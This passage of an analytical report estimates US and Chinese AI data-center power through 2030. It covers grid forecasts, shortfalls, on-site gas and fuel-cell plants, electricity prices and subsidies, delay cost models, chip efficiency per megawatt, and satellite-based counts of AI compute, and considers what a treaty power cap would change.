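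| Forecast of US data-center use in 2030 | Terawatt-hours | Average gigawatts | Main input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 649 (521–843) | 74 (59–96) | Chip and server shipments |
| EPRI | 390–800 | 45–91 | Operating, unfinished and announced sites |
| International Energy Agency | 430 | 49 | Shipments, as of early 2025 |

The forecasts differ partly because of their age. The International Energy Agency used a method much like Berkeley Lab's, but its data predate the latest jump in orders. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research group, adds up sites state by state, so its result depends on how many announced projects go ahead. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* forecasts that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity in 2030, 60 percent higher than its previous scenarios.

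Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis are far more bullish. They combine data on individual buildings with forecasts of chip supply and AI revenue. They expect annual additions to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, which would bring the five-year total to roughly 250. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to companies in the business, which is a reason for some caution. But Berkeley Lab's shipment data end in November 2025 and miss a year of very fast growth.

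Some of the apparent disagreement arises because some figures measure average demand and others measure connection capacity. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, since they keep a margin for backup and maintenance. The 74 gigawatts of average demand that Smith and colleagues forecast for 2030 would therefore require about 148 gigawatts of connections. A treaty that capped connections at 74 gigawatts would be about twice as strict as one that capped average demand at 74 gigawatts.

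None of these numbers is for AI alone. In the reference case, AI servers account for 55 percent of data-center electricity in 2030, an average of about 41 gigawatts. Smith and colleagues explicitly exclude grid limits. In the simple model of the uncapped path, this means they forecast N × w, the power that the available chips could use, and assume that E will keep up.

### Estimates of the shortfall

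According to Xinhua, Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to be 70 gigawatts short. On-site gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects would reduce the shortfall to 33 gigawatts. An earlier Morgan Stanley estimate put the shortfall at 44 gigawatts.

The 97 gigawatts must be new demand, because otherwise the bank would be forecasting that the grid will supply only 27 gigawatts, less than existing data centers already use. On that reading, the bank expects the grid to serve 27 gigawatts of additional load and on-site plants to serve another 37. Data centers can't use more power than they are supplied, so the 33-gigawatt shortfall can't occur in 2028. Companies will either leave some buildings unpowered or find power that the bank didn't count.

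The grid operator PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available during the few hours a year when demand is highest. In the auction for the year beginning in June 2027, it secured about 134.5 gigawatts. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, this leaves a reserve margin of 14.4 percent, about 6.5 gigawatts short of the 20 percent target. They also cite the 2025 assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards. The assessment found that 13 of 23 areas face shortfalls over the next decade.

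A reserve deficit means that the risk of blackouts is above the operator's standard, not that blackouts are certain. It still gives the operator a good reason to refuse new customers who want firm power around the clock.

Nameplate capacity overstates what new plants contribute at those hours, as it does in China. American planners credit each plant with an "effective load carrying capability", the firm demand it allows the grid to serve. Solar and batteries are each adding more than 20 gigawatts of nameplate capacity a year, but each additional solar farm or four-hour battery adds less firm capacity once the grid has plenty of them. After these discounts, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect only about 15 gigawatts of new firm capacity a year, rising to more than 20 by 2030. The China Electricity Council estimated that China would add about 100 gigawatts of effective capacity in 2026,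 though the two definitions probably differ. SemiAnalysis calculates that spare firm capacity across the American grid is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

### Equipment, permits and neighbors

Gas plants are the obvious source of firm power, but few will open soon. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect less than 10 gigawatts of new gas capacity in each of 2026 and 2027. Buyers now wait three to four years for a gas turbine or for the large transformer that connects it to the grid, up from about 18 months. The NYU institute puts the wait for transformers at four to five years. It also points out that China is the world's largest producer of transformers, switchgear and substations, so the American buildout depends partly on Chinese factories.

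Transmission lines are another obstacle. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. This can be true even though PJM has a deficit, just as China can have a surplus and still face tight evening peaks. Much more electricity would be available to a data center that could switch off on the worst days of the year.

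Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. By late 2025, local officials had delayed or blocked at least 16 projects worth $64 billion, according to figures from the research firm Data Center Watch reported in Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI energy nexus*. Officials in states including Georgia, Illinois and Missouri were turning to moratoria on new developments, and New York's moratorium followed in July 2026. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs count of 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed since January, 76 of them directly linked to local opposition.

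Residents object to noise, pollution and the loss of farmland, but electricity bills may be the most powerful issue. Utilities spread much of the cost of new plants and lines over all their customers, so if a planned data center never opens, households can have to pay for equipment that nobody needs. The quality of forecasts is therefore a political question as well as a technical one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports that utilities' five-year spending plans grew by 20 percent in a year.

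A moratorium in one state delays a project but doesn't reduce national AI power if the project moves to another state, and Texas has welcomed many such projects. Widespread moratoria, however, would reduce the AI power the US is projected to have without a treaty cap.

The federal government can speed up parts of the process. In December 2025, federal regulators cleared the way for technology companies to connect data centers directly to power plants (AP News, 2025). Data centers can then avoid part of the wait for new lines, but diverting an existing plant's output leaves less power for everyone else. Texas, whose grid is mostly outside federal jurisdiction, addresses this with conditions. Under two arrangements it had approved by May 2026, the data center must cut its consumption or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an instruction, and the plant must return its full output to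 the grid within the same period.

### Building power plants on site

Many developers plan to generate their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection. A study by the research firm Cleanview found that a third of currently planned data centers would do so, mostly with gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. One Texas project, GW Ranch, is planning 7.65 gigawatts.

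Plans are easy to announce, so orders are better evidence. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. Manufacturers have sold out of large turbines until after 2030, so buyers have turned to fuel cells and smaller engines that utilities rarely want. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each.

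Companies are willing to pay a lot to get power quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which AI developers can earn back in about 20 days of revenue at current prices. Buyers of other companies' turbine delivery slots have paid at least 16 percent above the fixed price. Some firms are converting old aircraft engines into generators, which can get a data center running in about two years, an analyst at Rystad Energy told Xinhua.

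So far, little of this equipment is producing power. Holbrook and colleagues count only about 3 gigawatts of American IT capacity that will run on on-site power by the end of 2026. Besides engines, a plant needs an air permit, a gas supply and skilled workers. One Texas campus applied for a permit for 5,230 megawatts but has contracted for enough gas to run only about 750 megawatts.

Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has run into several of these problems. Its developer designed two gas plants to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year each, the threshold for a slower federal review. After 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which pollute far less. In August the state's Supreme Court paused the new permit proceeding. The gas pipeline missed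 its contractual opening date the same month, and regulators had not yet approved its route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the full 2.45 gigawatts in mid-2028 if the remaining obstacles are cleared.

An off-grid data center also has to keep its own electricity stable. At xAI's first Memphis site, the chips' demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. The company installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the load. Owners may also have to accept more interruptions, which are easier to accept for AI than for banking. Meta has already built AI data centers without backup generators.

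The same tolerance allows more flexible use of the grid. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* explains that a training run can save its progress, pause and resume later or at another site. A company can also send users' requests to a distant data center, because generating an answer takes much longer than transmitting it. A utility could therefore connect such a customer before securing enough firm capacity for the worst hours of the year. The owner loses a few hours' use of expensive chips, but this costs far less than waiting two years for a connection.

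### Is power really the limit on American AI?

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Epoch considers overstated the popular argument that China will win the AI race by default because it is good at building power and America is bad at it. Epoch's other work indicates the scale of the problem. *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI data-center capacity at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025 and reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. OpenAI's Stargate sites should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, although only 0.3 gigawatts was operating in April 2026.

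Companies don't need to find all their power in one place. Epoch outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, an average of less than a gigawatt each. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they split training up this way.

Opinion elsewhere has moved in the opposite direction since Epoch published its argument. Goldman Sachs's head of digital infrastructure investment banking called power "probably the forever bottleneck" in the report that Mills covers. Sercy and Reed, in *The Arithmetic of Availability*, expect demand to run into long-standing limits on new capacity before 2030. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites an Epoch projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. At the same growth rate, they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, which is more electricity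 than all American customers buy today.

The starting figure of 5 gigawatts looks low beside Epoch's later estimate of 30 gigawatts worldwide. But Horton is mainly concerned with the 2030s, so Epoch could be right about this decade and Horton about the next. Gas engines and flexible loads can add tens of gigawatts to a system that already averages several hundred, but they are a much less convincing way to double it.

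There is also direct evidence of a chip shortage. Analysts at the market research firm IDC told Smith and colleagues that production of the silicon dies inside AI chips was holding back the market. If that is still true, extra power plants would mainly let companies choose better sites and open data centers earlier. A company may also face both shortages at once, with chips waiting for a late substation in one state and an empty, fully powered hall in another.

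The SemiAnalysis work supports both sides of the dispute. It finds that the grid has no spare capacity, but that the AI industry keeps growing because customers can afford to build around it. The evidence is strong that the grid limits where and how quickly American companies build, but considerably weaker that electricity determines how much they build nationwide.

### How much AI power the United States could deliver by 2030

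If half to two-thirds of the world's 30 gigawatts of capacity was in the United States in late 2025, the country had roughly 15 to 20 gigawatts as a starting point.

New firm supply of 15 to 20 gigawatts a year would add 75 to 100 gigawatts to the grid over five years. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers will account for a third of the growth in American electricity demand from 2024 to 2030, so their share of the new supply would be 25 to 33 gigawatts. The estimate assumes that nearly all of this goes to AI, and it converts grid power to IT power using Berkeley Lab's ratio of about 1.14 for AI facilities.

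On-site plants need spare machines and power for cooling, so a gigawatt of engines supports less than a gigawatt of chips. For each gigawatt of IT power, the Shackelford campus has about 1.5 gigawatts of engines, and Project Jupiter plans almost 1.9 gigawatts of fuel cells. The high case uses the Shackelford ratio and assumes that all 75 gigawatts of orders are running in the United States by 2030. The low case uses the Jupiter ratio and assumes that only a quarter are.

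| Gigawatts in 2030 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI facilities | 15 | 20 |
| New supply from the grid | 25 | 33 |
| Both, converted to IT power | 35 | 46 |
| On-site plants, IT power | 10 | 50 |
| Total IT power | 45 | 96 |

Demand could easily reach this range. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Electricity would limit the sector's growth near the low end of the range, but chips or money would probably run out first near the high end, unless demand grows as fast as SemiAnalysis expects.

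Most of the uncertainty comes from on-site generation, which varies by 40 gigawatts between the two cases, compared with 11 gigawatts for all power supplied through the grid. The total could exceed even the high case, which excludes engines and fuel cells that companies order after September 2026 and install before 2030.

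## Electricity prices and data-center cost models

Electricity prices affect a country's uncapped path through B, the construction it can afford. China's cheapest power is in the inland provinces where the government wants data centers built, but the saving on electricity is small compared with the cost of the chips.

### What data centers pay

In August 2026, electricity in Ulanqab cost 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. That is about 5 US cents at the article's exchange rate of 6.74 yuan to the dollar. Fortune (2026) gives the same price for the cheapest power in Ningxia and Gansu, farther west.

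Ordinary industrial customers pay roughly twice the Ulanqab rate, even inland. Under State Grid Shaanxi's tariff for February 2026, large users paid 0.61 yuan per kilowatt-hour, plus 32 yuan a month for each kilowatt of peak demand. A data center with a steady load would pay about 0.65 yuan (9.7 cents) per kilowatt-hour, including the demand charge. The off-peak rate alone was 0.33 yuan, about the same as the all-day rate in Ulanqab. In Henan, in central China, a tariff posted by the Pingdingshan municipal government works out to 10.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in August.

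The page *China electricity prices*, which draws on official sources in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, gives a coastal price of 11.5 cents for businesses in June 2025. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* implies about 11 cents for Beijing and Shanghai. Fortune's figure of 25 cents for the same two cities is hard to reconcile with either.

EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) reports an average U.S. industrial price of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August, up 7.3 percent from a year earlier. State averages for all customers, such as those in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Average U.S. Electricity Prices*, overstate what a large data center pays because they include households. In Georgia, industrial customers paid 7.21 cents in 2024, 37 percent less than the state average, according to EIA's *Electric Power Annual* (2025). A similar discount in Virginia would put the industrial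 price there at about 7 cents.

| Place | US cents per kWh | Date | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 4.7–5.2 | August 2026 | Data centers |
| Shaanxi | 9.7 | February 2026 | Large industrial, steady load |
| Henan | 10.1 | August 2026 | Large industrial, steady load |
| Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou | 11.5 | June 2025 | Businesses |
| Georgia | 7.2 | 2024 | Industrial |
| Arizona | 7.9 | 2024 | Industrial |
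| Texas | 10.2 | 2025 | All |
| Virginia | 11.4 | 2025 | All |
| US average | 9.6 | August 2026 | Industrial |

Huang and Spegele (2025) wrote in *China's AI power play* that some Chinese data centers pay less than half what American ones do for electricity. That is about right for Ulanqab when compared with the American industrial average, since its price is 49 to 54 percent of that average. Ulanqab's discount is closer to 30 percent when compared with a cheap American state such as Georgia.

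Some reports put the Chinese price even lower, at about 3 cents. The Economist (2026) attributes that figure to official data and says it is around half of what many American data centers pay. China Daily (2026), citing Washington Post calculations, says it is a third, so the two must be using different American prices. Three cents is only about 0.2 yuan, well below even Shaanxi's off-peak rate, so the figure may reflect subsidies or leave out some grid charges.

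Most Chinese data centers probably don't get prices close to these. Flowers, Thompson and Feng found in *Powering China's data centres* that development was still concentrated in coastal cities in mid-2025, although it was spreading inland. They expect Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang to account for nearly a third of Chinese data-center demand in 2030.

### Subsidies for Chinese chips

Several local governments in China cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that use Chinese chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), citing a Financial Times report, says that Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips that September. Bills then rose for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent because the domestic replacements use more power. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer the discount and that data centers with foreign chips don't qualify.

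The discount is roughly large enough to offset the extra electricity that Chinese chips use. Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity* cites an estimate that these chips are 30 to 50 percent less efficient than the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. A chip that is half as efficient uses twice the electricity for the same work, so halving the electricity price keeps the bill the same.

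According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, the subsidized price is about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour, and separate cash incentives can cover about a year of running costs. If 0.4 yuan were half the normal price, the normal price would be 0.8 yuan, more than large users pay in Shaanxi or Henan, so many sites probably get less than the maximum discount. Ulanqab's lower price may already include a subsidy.

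### The saving for a one-gigawatt data center

A data center that draws one gigawatt all year (8.76 billion kilowatt-hours) would save about $406 million if it paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of the American average of 9.64 cents.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of building a frontier data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. By Epoch's breakdown, a little over $20 billion is for computing equipment and the rest is for buildings, power and cooling. If the equipment lasts 4 years and everything else lasts 15, the cost comes to about $5.8 billion per gigawatt each year before interest.

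| Chinese price | American price | Annual saving | Share of annual construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 9.64 cents | $406 million | 7% |
| 5 cents | 7.5 cents | $219 million | 4% |
| 3 cents | 9.64 cents | $582 million | 10% |

An 8 percent discount on computing equipment would save a company as much as the first row shows. The saving is smaller if the site doesn't run at full power. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes 60 percent utilization for a 400-megawatt site and calls electricity essentially a rounding error. It estimates that three years of electricity would cost about $350 million in China and just under $600 million in the United States.

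Alibaba Cloud claims a much larger saving of 5 billion yuan ($742 million) a year for a one-gigawatt data center in Ulanqab, according to Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in North China became an AI powerhouse* (2026). But the comparison is with other Chinese cities, and the claim implies that they charge about 0.9 yuan (13 cents) per kilowatt-hour. On those figures, a company would save more by moving inland to Ulanqab from one of those cities than by moving there from an average American site.

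Electricity makes up a much larger share of data-center costs when chips are excluded. China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026) puts electricity at 60 to 70 percent of data centers' operating costs, which don't include buying equipment. Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026) reports that a solar developer plans to build one gigawatt of IT capacity in Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, for $3.6 billion. That low price probably also excludes the chips, since it would cover the buildings and electrical systems but only a fraction of the chips.

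### Carnegie's model of delay

The Carnegie Endowment model estimates the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries, not including China. It counts revenue, construction, equipment, running costs and taxes over 12 years, and resale value at the end. It discounts future money at 6 percent a year after inflation, because a dollar earned later is worth less than one earned now.

The illustrative American site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, pays 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and replaces its chips every four years. It initially earns $10 per chip-hour and sells 70 percent of the available hours. The site is worth about $10 billion, averaged over one case in which the owner waits for a grid connection and another in which the site runs on gas generators until the connection arrives.

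| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months later | $877 million |
| Opening a year later | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening 6 months later | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening 3 months later | $178 million |

Because a year's delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price, Carnegie concludes that companies should be willing to pay at least double for electricity to open a year sooner. In the model, losses rise in proportion to the price, so the break-even point is about 2.2 times the starting price, or nearly 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. This helps explain why American developers buy expensive on-site generators instead of waiting for a grid connection.

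The cost of delay depends heavily on the discount rate. Postponing $10 billion of value by a year costs about $570 million at 6 percent, which is close to Carnegie's result, and about $900 million at 10 percent. The cost model leaves out what an AI developer loses if a rival trains a better AI model during the delay, so it may understate the cost for the leading companies.

Carnegie's figures also give a rough value for cheap Chinese power. Cutting the price from 7.5 cents to 5 would add about $147 million to the value of the 100-megawatt site, and opening three months sooner would add more.

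Speed could therefore be a bigger Chinese advantage than price. Caixin Global puts construction time at 6 to 12 months in China and 12 to 24 in the United States, and Alibaba Cloud says its modular design takes only 100 days. But one large Chinese site took more than 15 months to get its first building working. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) uses satellite images to date the start of land clearing to March 2024 and the first working building to July 2025. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, powered its first phase in 13 months, according to Carnegie, although many American projects take much longer.

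Opening a data center early is valuable only if there are chips to install. ChinaTalk reports that many Chinese data centers sit idle, partly for lack of advanced chips and partly for lack of demand.

### When cheap power offsets inefficient chips

The electricity bill for a unit of computation is the price of power divided by the computation that each megawatt supports. If p is the price, e is compute per megawatt and cooling overhead is the same in both countries, the two bills are equal when

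p(China) / p(US) = e(China) / e(US)

A Chinese data center whose chips do half as much per watt therefore needs electricity at half the American price.

ChinaTalk compares a 400-megawatt site filled with 2,154 racks of Nvidia GB200s to one filled with 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems. Each Huawei system is faster than an Nvidia rack but draws about four times the power. ChinaTalk assumes that memory speed limits training, and estimates that the Nvidia site could reach about 248,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) and the Huawei site about 128,000, or 52 percent as much computation from the same power.

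| Chips in the Chinese data center | Computation per watt, relative to GB200 | Break-even price against 9.64 cents | Break-even price against 7.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, training | 91% | 8.8 cents | 6.9 cents |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384, training | 52% | 5.0 cents | 3.9 cents |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384, inference | about 26% | 2.5 cents | 1.9 cents |

The last row assumes that the GB200 runs inference in a compact number format that the Huawei system doesn't support. ChinaTalk estimates that this format would nearly double the Nvidia chip's performance. Ulanqab's price of 5 cents is almost exactly the break-even price for training against an average American site. It isn't low enough to match a site that pays 7.5 cents, or to make up for the gap in inference.

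Chip prices still differ when electricity bills are equal. ChinaTalk puts an Nvidia GB200 rack at $2.6 million and a Huawei CloudMatrix 384 at $8 million, or about $22,600 and $32,500 per petaflop. Four years of electricity at full load adds about $4,700 per petaflop to each, at 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 5 cents in China. On these figures, computation would cost 19 percent more in China than in the United States even if China's electricity were free.

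Less efficient chips also need more construction and cooling for the same computation. ChinaTalk estimates that construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. But the Huawei site needs almost twice the megawatts, so its construction costs about 16 percent more per unit of computation.

The hardware prices are uncertain, and ChinaTalk's American site comes to about $24 billion per gigawatt, less than Epoch's typical figure. Epoch's estimates for individual sites suggest a much wider gap in total cost. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus to cost more than $100 billion for about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly $20,000 per H100-equivalent. The VNET campus in Ulanqab, which Epoch believes uses Huawei chips, comes to about $68,000 per H100-equivalent. But Epoch's cost for VNET is about $38 million per megawatt at nearly every stage, so it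 looks like an estimate based on power capacity rather than a record of actual spending.

The Economist quotes Lin Boqiang, a more optimistic energy economist at Xiamen University, who expects China's power advantage to more than make up for its weaker chips by the late 2020s. "All we have to do is keep building," Lin says. This could give China a lot of computation if Chinese factories make enough chips and the government or the companies accept the higher cost.

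### What a megawatt cap would change

A power cap would stop China from using cheap electricity to make up for weaker chips. Huawei links many weaker chips into one system, which uses more energy, but The Economist notes that this matters less when electricity is cheap. To match the 400-megawatt American site in ChinaTalk's analysis, China could build a Huawei site of about 780 megawatts. Electricity for the extra 380 megawatts would cost about $165 million a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, on top of roughly $6 billion for the additional chips and construction. If both countries were limited to 400 megawatts, China would have about half as much computing capacity as the US, however little it paid for power.

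Once a power cap binds, the price of electricity matters much less than how much computation each megawatt produces. Carnegie's 100-megawatt site initially earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.70 for every kilowatt-hour it could draw, and pays 7.5 cents for each. An operator that couldn't get more power would gain far more from a 10 percent improvement in efficiency than from free electricity.

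If China reached the power cap, its subsidies would work against it, because they reward data centers for using scarce power on less efficient chips. Beijing would have a stronger reason to buy foreign chips or fund more efficient domestic ones. None of this would happen while a chip shortage kept China below the cap.

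## Counts of AI chips and data-center megawatts in each country

Epoch AI produces most public estimates of how much AI hardware each country has. It counts chips using sales and customs records, and data centers using satellite images and permits. Its figures give rough values for N × w, the power that a country's chips could use, and for e, the computation a country gets from each megawatt.

### Chips from sales and customs records

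Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the group estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports. These sources show roughly how many chips a company sold but often not where the chips went.

Customs records help show how many AI chips each country has. *US Alone Takes Over 70 Percent of Global AI Computing Power* (Ho, 2026) reports that manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border on the way to a data center. Chips that China makes and keeps don't appear in these records, so Epoch adds an estimate of Chinese production.

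Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Ho notes that China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

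Customs records have serious gaps. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that the United States and Taiwan both reported about $13 billion of trade in AI-related products in July 2025, but the United States put most of it under one product code while Taiwan put more under two others. Tracking a single code would therefore give different totals for the same shipments. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

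### Data centers from satellite images

Epoch finds sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power the building can support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two main formulas, which in simplified form are:

IT power = cooling units × capacity of each unit / cooling overhead

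Number of chips = IT power / power per chip, including its share of the other equipment

Epoch estimated that a Google data center in Omaha had 210.5 megawatts of cooling, based on its seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. This was almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch initially mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. It now expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value is usually between 71 and 140.

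Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. Local governments also differ in which permits they publish. The Federal Reserve treats counts of Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little information about them is public. Company statements do not reliably fill these gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found inconsistencies.

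But coverage is improving quickly. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten's earlier estimate was 15 percent of frontier chips.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI estimated its capacity in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The estimate excludes the north zone because the buildings there have too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. The equipment on four other buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lowers this to 216 megawatts because only about 76 percent of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. Three of the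 four buildings, with 170 megawatts between them, were running by August. One clue was a colored ghost image on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning.

Epoch inferred which chips each building contained from what Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. It estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

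The evidence is better for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, because the company disclosed the number of chips and megawatts in a stock-market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and at least 330,000 GB300s. The table also lists three other American sites, using data from Epoch AI, including its *Colossus 1* (2026).

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
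|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |

Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity but 18 percent of its IT power. The 14-fold gap in computing capacity is due more to size than to efficiency, since Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much IT power and 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt.

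Epoch inferred Horinger's chips from the site's power, so the 476 figure isn't an independent measurement. The ratio mostly reflects the specifications of the chips Epoch assumed. The American advantage also depends on the site. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the most power of any AI data center Epoch tracks, but only about 1.7 times Horinger's compute per megawatt.

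Horinger's next building may lower the site's efficiency. Epoch expects the building to open in early 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts. That is only 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt, although this measure understates the 950DT's performance on some workloads.

Horinger had cheap, plentiful power, but its first AI building still opened 20 months after land clearing began. Colossus 2, helped by an existing building and its own gas turbines, started its first chips in under 8 months.

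Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's in Ulanqab and another of Huawei's in Wuhu. The AI developer DeepSeek plans a larger data center in Ulanqab, of about one gigawatt, and part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for the site and that the schedule depends on Huawei's output. Those chips would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly half an H100 each, which is close to what Horinger has now. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan.

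Envision, a Chinese energy company, says it has completed the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility in the same city, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). A completed facility can still lack some of the chips it was built to hold.

### Gigawatts of AI in each country

Epoch's estimate of about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide dates from around the start of 2026. More recent data on the 96 sites Epoch tracks allow a rough update. Those sites have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. If they have 46 percent of the world's computing capacity, and other sites get as much computation from each megawatt, the world has about 33 gigawatts of IT power, or 43 gigawatts of facility power.

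This is probably low, because Epoch mostly tracks sites that opened in 2024 or later, and older sites use more power for the same computation. Extrapolating from the 30 gigawatts gives a higher figure of 54 gigawatts of facility power by the end of 2026, though some of the chips would not yet be installed. This assumes that total capacity grows as fast as the power that new chips need, which is about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware becomes about 1.4 times as efficient each year, so power grows more slowly than computing power.

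China needs more electricity for the same computation, so splitting 33 gigawatts by each country's share of computation, which gives the United States 24 and China 3, understates China's share of the power. If Chinese sites get half as much computation from each megawatt as sites elsewhere, China's 10 percent of world computation takes as much power as 20 percent would elsewhere. The United States, with 72 percent of computation, would then have 72/110 of the power, or 65 percent, and China would have 20/110, or 18 percent.

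The low and high columns below use the ends of Epoch's coverage interval. They also vary China's compute per megawatt between 40 and 100 percent of the rest of the world's. The 40 percent figure is roughly the ratio of Horinger's compute per megawatt to Colossus 2's.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World IT power (GW) | 19 | 33 | 50 |
| US share of power | 63% | 65% | 72% |
| China's share of power | 10% | 18% | 22% |
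| US IT power (GW) | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| China's IT power (GW) | 2 | 6 | 11 |

The extremes are unlikely because each combines two errors in the same direction.

A separate count of China's chips supports the central figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has bought 460,000 H100-equivalents legally, smuggled in 452,000 and made 904,000 itself, for a total of about 1.8 million. At Horinger's 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, they would need 3.8 gigawatts. Huawei's expected output in 2026 would need nearly 2 gigawatts more, bringing the total to a little under 6. The older Nvidia chips that China bought legally provide fewer than 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt and the smuggled ones provide more, so the errors partly cancel out.

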